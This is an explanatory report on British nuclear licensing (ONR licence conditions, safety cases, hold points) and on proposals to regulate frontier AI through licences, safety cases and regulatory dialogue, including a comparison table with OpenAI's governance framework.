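# Nuclear site licence conditions, hold points and regulatory dialogue as a model for AI oversight

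## British nuclear licensing and frontier AI development in outline

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain. No company may build or run a nuclear power station there without a site licence from ONR, which normally carries 36 standard conditions that bind the company for as long as the licence lasts. The company writes its own safety procedures and its own argument that the plant is safe. ONR's inspectors examine both, and at chosen points in a project the company must stop until ONR lets it continue. Some writers on AI governance propose that governments oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in a similar way. This section outlines how a nuclear site in Britain gets and keeps its permission to operate, and how a company makes a frontier model and puts it into use.

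### ONR and the site licence

Britain has licensed nuclear sites since the early 1960s, and the system now rests mainly on two statutes. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a site needs a licence before anyone installs or operates a reactor or certain other nuclear plant there. The Act also makes the operator liable for injury and damage from a nuclear accident, whether or not it was at fault, for up to 30 years after the event, and requires it to hold insurance or other funds to pay claims. The Energy Act 2013 created ONR as a statutory corporation, which took over from its predecessor as regulator in 2014. ONR regulates nuclear safety, ordinary health and safety on nuclear sites, security, safeguards (accounting for nuclear material) and the transport of radioactive material. The site licence concerns only nuclear safety. ONR recovers its costs from the companies that apply for or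 hold licences.

Parts of this may soon change. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) notes that a government task force on nuclear regulation reported in November 2025, and that the government's response could significantly change the rules for new nuclear projects.

Only a body corporate, which in practice means a company, may hold a licence. The company holding it, called the licensee, is legally responsible for safety on the site and cannot transfer the licence. A new owner of the site must satisfy ONR in its own right, and ONR revokes the old licence as it grants the new one. Each licence names a site and lists the installations on it, which can be reactors, fuel factories, reprocessing plants or stores for spent fuel. The licensing rule does not cover fusion plants or reactors that are part of a ship or other vehicle.

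A licence has no expiry date and can run from the first construction work through decades of operation to the final clean-up. It must be in force before the company starts any construction that matters for nuclear safety, which usually means before it pours the first structural concrete. ONR prefers to grant licences well before then, because the licence conditions apply to everything the company does once it is licensed.

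According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) in *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), ONR assesses a licence applicant's capability, organisation and resources, its planned activities and the safety case for them, and the location. The company behind Sizewell C, a planned twin-reactor power station on the Suffolk coast, applied in June 2020. ONR's first assessment left two matters open, the agreement among the shareholders and the ownership of land at the site. The company resolved both, ONR reassessed the application, and the licence took effect on 7 May 2024, nearly four years after the company applied. The company still needs ONR's permission at key stages of construction and commissioning, up to the start of commercial operation.

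ONR controls the licensee mainly through the licence conditions. When it grants a licence, ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety, and it may add, vary or revoke conditions at any time afterwards. Breaking a condition is a crime, committed both by the licensee and by any person with duties on the site who did what the condition forbids. In England, Wales and Scotland, the maximum penalty in the higher courts is two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. ONR can also revoke the licence, but the company keeps its responsibilities, usually until ONR confirms in writing that nothing left on the site poses any danger from radiation, or until another licensee takes over the site.

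### Goals, rules and reasonable practicability

Most of ONR's 36 licence conditions are goal-setting, meaning that they state the result the operator must achieve and leave the operator to show how it will do so. Prescriptive regulation instead specifies the technical requirements.

Licence condition 15 (LC15), for example, requires the licensee to have "adequate arrangements for the periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". Throughout British nuclear regulation, "arrangements" means the licensee's own written procedures for meeting a condition. The whole plant needs periodic review because a reactor that met every standard when it opened will fall behind as its components wear and engineers learn more about what can go wrong. LC15 doesn't specify how often to carry out the review or which components to cover, so the licensee decides both and has to defend its decisions.

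A prescriptive rule for the same purpose might read: "The licensee shall review the safety of each reactor every ten years, shall inspect the components in Schedule A by the methods in Schedule B, and shall send its report to the regulator within 90 days." An inspector could check most of that with a calendar and a list. To check compliance with LC15, the inspector has to judge whether this licensee's arrangements are adequate for this plant. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, advises them to expect a robust justification for any gap between reviews longer than ten years, so a licensee with a good enough reason could exceed that figure.

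A general duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 underlies the licence conditions. It requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to DESNZ, a licensee starts from recognised good practice and, where that does not settle the matter, adds safety measures until it can show that the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The licensee must therefore adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than its benefit, and the duty applies even when the risk is already low.

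### The safety case

A licensee uses a safety case to show that it has met these duties. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity or system is safe enough in a stated context. ONR expects a reader to be able to follow it from claims, through arguments, to evidence.

A claim is an assertion that the licensee undertakes to show is true. In ONR's example, the claim is that nuclear fuel, which is sealed in metal tubes or similar cladding, will stay intact and so contain its radioactive products, both in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. The argument is the reasoning that supports the claim. Here it might be that the cladding fails only above a certain temperature, that it stays far below that temperature in normal operation, and that in each anticipated fault the reactor shuts down and cooling continues, so the cladding never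 gets that hot. The evidence supports each step of the argument and can include calculations of heat flow, laboratory tests on cladding, studies confirming that the computer code predicts temperatures correctly, and records from reactors already running. If the tests covered only new cladding and the reactor will hold old cladding, the argument has a gap that a competent reader can locate.

The safety case for a whole power station is a set of documents, usually with an overall safety report at the top, reports on particular facilities or activities below it, and extensive analyses, test data and training records at the bottom. The case also provides working instructions, including operating limits, maintenance schedules, staffing levels and emergency plans. Its main purpose is to guide how operators run the station, so it fails if they don't follow it.

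The licensee owns the safety case and remains legally responsible for it, even if contractors wrote most of it. At the early design stage, the case consists largely of intentions and principles. ONR expects an adequate case before each new stage begins, and fully developed arguments and evidence by the time of operation. It also asks the licensee for a balanced account that identifies weaknesses, optimism and uncertainty in the case and explains what the licensee is doing about them.

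### Permissioning

Permissioning is regulation in which certain activities may not start until the regulator permits them. Outside the nuclear industry, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, uses it for offshore oil and gas installations, large chemical sites, explosives and asbestos removal. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* reserves it for work with significant hazard, risk or public concern, for instance where one chain of events could kill several people. The permission may be a licence, a consent, or the regulator's acceptance of a safety case.

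Under permissioning, work waits while the regulator is undecided, whereas under ordinary inspection it continues unless an inspector finds a reason to stop it.

A nuclear site licence is a permission, and during the life of the site ONR also controls selected steps through hold points, which are points in a project that the licensee may not pass until the hold is released. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) requires the effort to be proportionate, with the closest attention going to the most hazardous activities and those the licensee may control least well. Routine work proceeds under the licensee's own arrangements, without a hold.

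### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the network does well at the tasks it receives. The companies that train frontier models, here called developers, take each model through roughly the same sequence of steps.

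Neither British statute nor US federal law requires a developer to get a regulator's permission at any of these steps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's approval before training or release. The developer therefore decides at every step, though who decides within the company and how much outsiders see vary from step to step.

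**Pre-training.** The developer chooses the network's design, the training data and the amount of computing power. The network then repeatedly predicts the next small piece of a vast body of text, computer code and often images, and each error shifts its weights slightly. A large run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. A run of this size normally requires senior management's approval because it ties up a large part of the company's money and chips. During the run, the researchers in charge monitor its progress and can pause it, change it or start again from a saved copy.

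**Reinforcement learning and other post-training.** Developers next turn the raw model into something people can use, partly by training it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is trained to repeat the behaviour that scored well. The task may be a mathematical problem with a known answer, a faulty program to repair, or a long job in which the model operates a computer on its own. The scores may come from an automatic check, human raters or another AI model. In this phase, developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Research teams choose the tasks and the scoring, usually without outside involvement.

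**Testing.** Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon or could break into a computer network unaided. Others examine conduct, including whether the model deceives its users and whether a determined person can get around its safeguards through prompting. Much of the testing takes place during training, on saved copies of the unfinished model. The developer's staff do most of it. Outside firms and government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, examine some models before release, by agreement with the developer. Several developers have published policies that state which test results call for stronger safeguards, but each developer judges whether its own results meet those descriptions.

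**Internal deployment.** Employees often start using a model well before the public can. They have it write software, run experiments, produce training data and help develop its successor. Management decides who may use the model and which of the company's systems it may access. Outsiders may learn of this use only when the developer publishes something about it, if at all.

**Release.** The developer can offer the model as a service, through an app or an interface that other companies' software connects to. The weights then stay on computers the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot then recall the copies. Many developers open access gradually, beginning with selected customers, and publish a report on their tests around the time of release. The company's leadership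 makes the release decision, in some companies after advice from an internal safety committee.

**Later updates.** A model keeps changing after deployment. Its developer may train it further, rewrite the standing instructions it receives with each conversation, loosen or tighten its filters, let it use more computing power on each answer, or connect it to new tools such as a web browser. Large changes usually bring a new version number and a fresh round of tests. Product and research teams make many of the smaller changes on their own authority, and users may not be told. If the weights are public, other people can also retrain the model without asking the developer.

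## The case for regulating frontier AI by permission and dialogue

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several schemes that would give regulators a say in developers' decisions about frontier models. Some would require a government licence or approval before a developer trains or releases a model. Others would have the developer present its own safety case to a regulator that follows its work closely. British nuclear regulation combines the two approaches, but few of the schemes are based on it.

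### Licences and approvals

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why frontier AI needs regulation of its own. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed. Once many people can use it, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms, and no later fine could have retrieved the copies.

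Licensing is the most preventive of the options these authors discuss. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would get it by showing that the model met safety standards. They doubt this would be enough, because someone could steal the weights before release, employees and hired testers would already be using the model, and a developer might never release it, using it instead to make other products to sell. They therefore also consider a licence for development, which could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. In 2023 they thought the burden of licensing might be out of proportion to the danger from the models of the day, and they reserved it for models that could threaten public safety on a large scale.

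*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could gradually come to require its approval for training and release. (IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency and NPT for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) At first, a developer only notifies the government that it is planning a very large training run. As models become more capable, the regulator also asks for a risk assessment, in which the developer argues that the run is acceptably safe and describes the capabilities it expects the model to have, its security and its testing plans. Eventually the developer cannot start the run until the regulator approves it. The rules for release tighten in a similar way. The developer begins by sharing its test results, and in time the regulator decides whether the developer may release the model, and can ask for more tests,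 stronger safeguards or further training.

Belfield would use computing power to decide which training runs to regulate, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, already included thresholds of this kind. To enforce the rules, Belfield suggests that governments let only compliant companies accumulate the advanced chips that such runs need. The scheme assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power, and Belfield concedes that it loses much of its appeal if they don't.

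*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval procedure, adapted mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would apply for authorisation to train, giving details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its abilities will progress. While the model trained under monitoring, the regulator and developer would draw up a document called the certification basis. The regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer would run these experiments after training. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a card stating how the developer may deploy the model and which safety measures must continue afterwards.

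That procedure involves plenty of dialogue, but the regulator writes the requirements, whereas a British nuclear licensee writes its own arrangements and safety case. The procedure also depends on a complete list of requirements and experiments that reliably test them, neither of which exists yet. *Certified Safe* lists both needs among the procedure's main difficulties.

### Safety cases and close supervision

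In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) are closer to British practice, since they would leave it to the developer to argue that its model is safe. They sketch a safety case for a model with roughly the abilities of 2024 models, released to anyone with a free account. The claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define for illustration as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. To support this argument, the developer consults experts on which abilities would make a catastrophe possible, then tests for those abilities, hires outsiders to attack the model and forecasts how much later improvements could increase its abilities.

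Evidence of these kinds probably cannot establish a probability as small as one in ten million, and the paper does not claim that its sketch would suffice for a real model. The sketch is more useful in how it treats change. It allows a margin for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case. The need for a new case depends on how much the model has changed, not on its version number.

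Buhl and colleagues describe several ways a regulator could use safety cases. It could receive them without any power to stop a release, and learn from them how the best developers work. It could use them to judge whether a developer had met a legal duty to manage risk, and could refuse a licence if the case was inadequate. It could also read them after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent. A government could therefore require safety cases without adopting permissioning.

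*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments first write the law as broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and let developers work out how to comply. Regulators would supervise them closely, with powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and might have permanent desks in the developers' offices. The paper favours a collaborative relationship because it would help the regulator acquire the expertise that companies now hold. It takes no position on whether developers should need licences, but suggests that they might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new model.

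They expect the law to become more specific as good practice settles and regulators gain experience. By their account, American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with concrete rules and later making more room for principles. In Britain, most licence conditions still state goals more than sixty years after licensing began. Nuclear experience therefore gives little reason to expect principles to become rules over time. It might still happen in AI if a few methods of testing and protection prove effective and every developer adopts them.

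### How much comes from nuclear regulation

Researchers often compare AI to nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Some study the years around 1940, when physicists first realised that a bomb was possible, while others look at deterrence and competition between states. Many ask whether AI needs an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. About seven address safety regulation within a single country, a relatively new interest, and these usually also cover other industries such as aviation, medicines and finance. Hatz gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as examples of the agencies they examine as possible models.

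Hatz counted 43 works that use a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, leaving out those that discuss the analogy without drawing recommendations from it. The count shows that many writers find the comparison useful, but not how many considered and rejected it.

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology object that AI is software, that private companies build it, that it changes fast and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still help by providing concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, giving examples of approaches that failed and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But Hatz accepts that directly transferring a policy requires a much closer resemblance. Adding hold points to AI development would be such a transfer, so its supporters have to show that AI resembles nuclear power in the respects that make hold points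 work.

The five proposals above rest on nuclear regulation to very different degrees.

| Proposal | Main precedents | Place of nuclear regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Medicines, for release; experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, for development | "Power generation" appears in a list of industries that need permission |
| Belfield | High-risk biological experiments and rocket launches, for approval of training runs | Nuclear plants serve as an example of safety cases |
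| *Certified Safe* | FAA certification of aircraft | Secondary at most, since the procedure follows aviation |
| Buhl and colleagues | Safety cases in nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways | ONR and the NRC appear together as examples |
| Schuett and colleagues | British financial regulation, for principles | The NRC illustrates detailed rules |

Buhl and colleagues come closest to describing the British system, but they give it only one sentence, on the requirement that a regulator approve a safety case before licensing someone to build or operate a facility. They leave out the hold points that follow the licence. *Mission critical* (2023), a policy briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, includes an entry on ONR among the regulators from which AI policy could learn. The entry describes ONR's mission, its legal remit and its wish to inspire public confidence,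 but not its licence conditions or hold points. Anyone making a case for the British method in particular has to assemble it from arguments that these authors made for broader purposes.

### Five premises

The case is that governments should set goals for frontier AI developers, require them to argue in writing that they have met those goals, make them wait at selected points until a regulator agrees they can proceed, and keep talking to them in between. It depends on five premises.

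1. **Developers know more than regulators about their models and how to make them safe.** Companies employ many of the leading safety researchers, give them full access to the models and pay them far more than a government can. Some of their knowledge is also hard to write down, so a duty to share information would not transfer all of it. The premise would be false if universities or government institutes could devise and test safety measures as well as the companies do. It could also be true and still not help much. To say that developers know more than regulators is not to say that they know enough, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models. If so, a developer told to write its own safety case may have no sound argument to offer.

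2. **Fixed rules date quickly.** For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Schuett and colleagues point to later research suggesting that it may work better to intervene directly in the model's internal representation of harmful behaviour. A law that required the older method could have kept it in place and left developers little reason to look for a better one. Rules would serve well enough if safety methods stopped changing, or if a regulator could revise its rules as fast as the methods changed. Some duties already suit a rule, such as a list of the facts that a developer must report about each model.

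3. **Danger grows at points that can be named in advance.** The start of a large training run and the first wide release are the obvious candidates, because the developer has to decide to do both. The premise would fail if dangerous abilities mostly appeared at unpredictable moments during training, or after release as people connected the model to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues give unexpected abilities as a reason to regulate, and the same fact makes it harder to know where to put a hold.

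4. **A regulator can judge the evidence.** Schuett and colleagues argue that it is much easier to assess whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify those practices from scratch, and that a regulator can ask independent experts for help. That would be wrong if reviewers could not tell a sound safety case from one that was merely well written. Other industries offer limited reassurance. According to Buhl and colleagues, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are, and critics have warned that they create false confidence.

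5. **Dialogue improves safety without costing the regulator its independence.** Regular contact should bring problems to light sooner than a formal submission would. The premise would be false if inspectors came to see risks as the company sees them, or if developers used the meetings to learn which arguments would pass.

The premises support different parts of the scheme. If developers know more than governments and rules go out of date quickly, governments should set goals and let companies choose the methods, but they could still enforce those goals with fines after something had gone wrong. Making a company wait is justified only if some harms cannot be undone, they tend to follow identifiable steps, and a regulator's review would catch enough of them to be worth the delay. Someone who accepts the first two premises but doubts the next two should prefer broad legal duties with heavy penalties,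 perhaps alongside safety cases that developers file for information only.

Schuett and colleagues hold that market pressure will lead developers to spend too little on safety, so they want close supervision. They admit that this does not settle the choice between principles and rules. A company that wants to cut corners may exploit the freedom a principle allows, or it may comply with the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. The British method also asks developers to point out the weaknesses in their own case for going ahead. It relies on them to be candid, and would therefore work worst with the companies that most need regulating.

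### Early objections to licensing

Anderljung and colleagues themselves raised several objections, including that regulation can increase the power of companies that already lead the market. A licence takes money and staff time that a rich company can spare but a new one may not have. Established companies also have the experts to influence what the standards require. The Ada Lovelace Institute worried in 2023 that a handful of companies might end up steering technology on which much of the economy depends, and a licence that kept out challengers would make that more likely.

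Some of the supporters run or work for AI companies, which adds to the suspicion. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who have publicly backed approval regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. A company might support licensing because it fears the technology, because it expects to gain from the barrier to entry, or both, so its support is weak evidence either way.

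Anderljung and colleagues replied that the system should be designed to counter this effect. They proposed light requirements for new entrants and government subsidies for smaller organisations' compliance costs. Belfield answered that the barrier already exists. If costs keep rising as they have, a frontier training run will soon cost billions of dollars, more than academic groups and start-ups can afford, with or without regulation. Only the few companies that crossed the threshold, each perhaps once or twice a year, would have to do the paperwork, and it would be a small part of their costs.

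This reply is convincing for small companies as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. It applies less well to a well-funded challenger that is large enough to cross the threshold but has never dealt with the regulator. Such a company would have to learn how to write an acceptable safety case while competing with rivals that had already submitted several. Under Belfield's scheme it could also lose access to chips if it failed to comply, so a regulator's mistake could stop it from competing. And if better methods let developers reach the same abilities with much less computing power, the government would have to either lower the threshold and bring in the small companies it had meant to spare, or keep the threshold and let dangerous models fall below it. The reply therefore depends heavily on Belfield's assumption about computing power.

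Anderljung and colleagues also warned that premature regulation could lock in immature methods and burden AI safety research, worsening the problem it was meant to solve. They recommended that governments first invest in standards and tests, update requirements regularly with technical advice, and keep the burden as low as possible. To reduce the risk that industry would capture a regulator short of expertise, they suggested that governments rotate staff between roles and make officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated.

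The advice to build up standards and tests first is sensible, but the same authors recognise that a government can also move too slowly for a technology that is advancing quickly. Belfield's gradual path partly addresses this problem. A government can require notice of training runs without an agreed test and with very few staff, and a regulator that receives these notices for a few years will know far more about what it might one day have to approve.

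## What the 36 licence conditions require of an operator

A British nuclear operator writes its own safety procedures, and the licence conditions turn them into legal obligations. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), to which ONR still refers applicants, prints all 36 conditions in 20 pages. The conditions are short because most use the same few sentences.

### The recurring form

The condition on training, LC10, has three paragraphs. The first requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" to train everyone on the site whose responsibilities may affect safety. The second requires it to submit to ONR for approval any part of those arrangements that ONR specifies. The third bars it from changing an approved part until ONR approves the change. Twenty-one of the 36 conditions contain some version of these clauses.

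A licensee can therefore break LC10 by having no training procedure, having one that is too weak for its plant, or having a good one that its managers ignore.

The approval clauses have no effect until ONR uses them. Until then, the licensee can rewrite its training procedure without asking anyone, as long as the new version is adequate. After approval, a licensee that changes the wording without permission breaks the condition, even if the new version is better. ONR can approve a proposed change in whole or in part, and LC1 lets it revise or withdraw an approval at any time. According to ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), approval is one of six powers the conditions give the regulator.

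Requiring the regulator's approval for every change to a document takes both sides time. ONR's predecessor had required approval of the emergency plans at a number of sites that now present little nuclear hazard, mostly closed reactors and former research sites. In ONR's *Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025), an inspector recommended ending this requirement at 15 of them. Even minor amendments had needed work by a site or project inspector and at least one specialist, a review by a more senior colleague and a director's signature. The sites would still have to keep adequate emergency arrangements under LC11, but could change them without ONR's approval. ONR would monitor the changes through roughly quarterly visits, emergency exercises and inspections, and could bring back the approval requirement if needed.

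The recommendation seemed to conflict with an International Atomic Energy Agency standard, which requires operators of such facilities to submit their emergency plans to the regulator "for approval". The inspector pointed out that the agency's glossary defines approval as any form of consent, and concluded that regular visits and inspections would be enough. That is a generous reading, since a regulator that observes changes to a plan has not obviously consented to them.

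EDF, which runs Britain's working nuclear power stations, had faced the same problem earlier. It had to get approval for every change to its approved operating rules, whether or not the change mattered for safety. ONR's *Review of regulation under licence condition 23* (2016) found that this created unnecessary work for both organisations. A regulator that requires approval for too many changes spends its inspectors' time on trivial ones, so the power works best when it covers only a few important provisions.

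### What the conditions cover

The handbook lists the conditions by number. By function, they fall into eight groups.

| Function | Conditions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and control of the site | LC1–5 | Site boundary, property deals, nuclear material entering and leaving |
| Records and information | LC6, 7, 16, 25 | Documents, incident reports, site plans, operating records |
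| People and organisation | LC9, 10, 12, 13, 17, 36 | Instructions, training, qualified staff, safety committee, management systems, resources |
| Emergencies and radiation doses | LC8, 11, 18 | Warning notices, emergency plans, doses to people |
| Justifying safety | LC14, 15 | Safety cases and their periodic review |
| Controlling change | LC19–22, 35 | Construction, design changes, commissioning, modifications, decommissioning |
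| Running the plant | LC23, 24, 26–31 | Operating limits, supervision, safety devices, maintenance, tests, shutdown |
| Radioactive waste | LC32–34 | Accumulation, disposal, leaks |

Some conditions give the licensee a plain duty without mentioning arrangements. LC27, for example, forbids it to operate a plant unless suitable safety devices are connected and in good working order.

ONR requires the company to have full arrangements for eight conditions by the time it applies for the licence. These conditions cover definitions, records, training, qualified staff, the safety committee, safety cases, management systems and organisational capability. Arrangements for the rest can follow by the time ONR grants the licence, or before the activity they govern begins. ONR therefore examines the organisation well before there is a reactor to inspect. It may also want a period of "shadow working",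 in which the applicant follows its arrangements as if it already held the licence, and ONR reviews how well they worked.

### The conditions that carry the system

**Safety cases (LC14 and LC15).** LC14 requires the operator to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design through to decommissioning. ONR may demand copies of any of these documents. The approval clause in LC14 covers the operator's procedure for writing safety cases, not the cases themselves. ONR controls a particular case mainly through other conditions, which let it withhold consent for the step the case is meant to justify. LC15 covers periodic review and also lets ONR order a review and choose its subject and timing.

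LC14 does not tell a company how to write a good safety case. *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* (Brookes-Mann, 2017), a consultant's paper, observed that long-established licensees had arrived at similar risk assessment methods because they had put many cases through ONR. Newer licensees had to work from ONR's general principles and could not be sure their approach was acceptable until they had submitted the case. The paper suggested that an approved code of practice for the industry would help newcomers most. A frontier developer writing its first safety case would be worse off than these newcomers, because no regulator has decades of published principles for AI.

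Licence condition 13 (LC13) requires each licensee to have a nuclear safety committee to advise it on safety. The committee needs at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. A meeting needs five members, including an independent one. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can have a member removed. The licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The committee has no veto, but if the licensee intends to reject its advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give reasons.

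**Construction, commissioning and change (LC19 to LC22).** LC19 governs the construction of new plant, LC20 covers changes to its design during construction, and LC21 covers commissioning, the testing that brings it into use. LC22 applies to modifications and experiments on existing plant. Under each condition, the licensee must divide the work into stages where appropriate and produce documents to justify its safety. ONR can specify that the licensee needs its consent before starting the work or moving to the next stage. It can also order the licensee to halt construction or a modification.

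Even if ONR specifies nothing, LC21 also bars the licensee from putting a plant into normal operation until it has completed the relevant tests and considered a report on them. The licensee must also have considered a safety case that takes account of every change since construction began. A finished plant usually differs somewhat from the original drawings, so the licensee has to justify the plant as built.

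**Operating rules (LC23).** For any operation that may affect safety, the licensee must produce a safety case that identifies the limits within which the operation is safe, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum number of working pumps. Operators must keep within these limits, called operating rules, at all times. ONR can require that some rules be submitted for its approval, and can agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily.

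**Shutdown (LC31).** If ONR directs the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process, the licensee must do so within the period ONR sets, and may not restart it without ONR's consent. The condition does not require ONR to prove that an accident is likely or to wait for the licensee to break another condition.

**Organisational capability (LC36).** The licensee must have enough money and staff to operate safely. It must also classify any proposed reorganisation by how much it could affect safety and justify it in writing, much as it would for a change to a machine. ONR can order the licensee to stop the reorganisation. For example, a company that wanted to merge two safety departments to save money might have to explain to ONR who would do their work afterwards.

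### One modification from proposal to completion

Suppose a licensee wants to replace the ageing controllers on a reactor's backup cooling pumps with digital ones. ONR's *LC22*, a guide updated in April 2026, describes what inspectors should expect of the licensee. The conditions would apply to the change in roughly this order.

1. The engineers first check whether the job is a modification under LC22. It is, because LC1 defines the word to include replacements and repairs as well as alterations to operations and safety cases. The company enters the job in a register so that nobody makes a conflicting change to connected equipment at the same time.

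2. The company classifies the job under LC22, normally by asking what could happen if someone designed or installed the controllers badly and no other safety system intervened. In the guide's highest category, the result could be a dose above about 5 millisieverts outside the site, which is nearly twice what an average person in Britain receives in a year. Such changes usually need ONR's approval in advance. In the next category, the hazard is mainly on the site and the company informs ONR. The two lowest categories do not normally involve ONR. Because the pumps help prevent an accident that could affect the public, this job probably belongs in the highest.

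3. The company writes a safety case for the change, using its LC14 arrangements. Among other things, the authors have to consider whether one software fault could disable every pump at once, a danger that separate analogue controllers might not have posed. They also have to consider whether operators could misread the new displays.

4. Independent reviewers assess the case, and the company refers it to the nuclear safety committee under LC13. It then submits the case to ONR, which may have specified under LC22 that work cannot start without its consent. The company's schedule should leave time for ONR's assessment after the internal reviews have finished.

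5. The company installs the controllers under its LC19 arrangements, perhaps on one pump at a time so that the others remain available. LC12 requires suitably qualified people to do the work, and LC26 requires qualified supervisors.

6. Under LC21, engineers test the controllers and recommission any safety system that they had to switch off during the work.

7. Before normal operation resumes, the company should update everything that depended on the old controllers. This can include the operating rules (LC23), operating instructions (LC24), maintenance schedule (LC28), training (LC10) and emergency plan (LC11). If ONR had approved one of the affected operating rules, the company needs a further approval to alter it.

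8. Finally, the company confirms that what it installed matches the approved design, files the records that LC6 requires and closes the job. Inspectors look for a backlog of jobs where the physical work is complete but the paperwork is not, because a backlog can indicate wider problems with training or management.

ONR also tells inspectors to check that companies have not split a serious modification into small pieces that would each fall into a lower category. The company should have assessed the combined effect of all the stages.

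### What AI developers put in writing

Frontier developers also write their own arrangements, and some now have a legal duty to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they face civil penalties if they do not follow it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, commits signatories to writing a similar document. Several companies also have voluntary policies that go further than the law requires.

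The *Frontier Governance Framework* is both OpenAI's framework under the Californian law and its public summary for the European code. It covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. For most of these, OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. It also still uses an older company policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sometimes goes beyond its legal duties.

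The table compares the main licence conditions with the nearest commitments in OpenAI's legal framework.

| Condition | Nearest commitment | What the framework lacks |
|---|---|---|
| LC7, incidents | A plan for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents | A regulator's power to specify further kinds of incident |
| LC13, safety committee | An internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee that oversees major changes to the framework | Required independent members, and a duty to tell a regulator about rejected advice |
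| LC14, safety cases | A written justification for accepting a model's risks, including conditions in which it may no longer hold | Full coverage of models used only inside the company |
| LC15, periodic review | A decision every six months on whether to update reports on the most capable models, and a yearly assessment of the framework | A regulator's power to order a review |
| LC19–21, construction and commissioning | Tests before deployment, and internal approval for further development | Stages that need outside consent |
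| LC22, modifications | Reassessment when further training or new uses materially change the risk | Classification of every change by the harm it could do if it went wrong |
| LC23, operating rules | Safeguards matched to a model's capabilities | Limits that a regulator has approved |
| LC31, shutdown | None | An outside order to stop |
| LC36, organisation | A statement of which OpenAI companies are responsible | Control over staffing cuts and reorganisations |

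The closest matches are in incident reporting and written justification. A nuclear inspector would welcome OpenAI's requirement to record when a justification might fail, because readers then know what to watch for. The match is weakest for conditions that let somebody outside the company intervene.

Most conditions about the physical site have no obvious use in AI, though a few have loose parallels. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models and restricts access to them, which serves some of the same purposes as fencing a site and controlling what enters it. Under LC5, a licensee needs ONR's consent to send most kinds of nuclear matter anywhere in the United Kingdom other than another relevant nuclear site. An AI version would require a developer to get consent before giving its weights to anyone else or publishing them.

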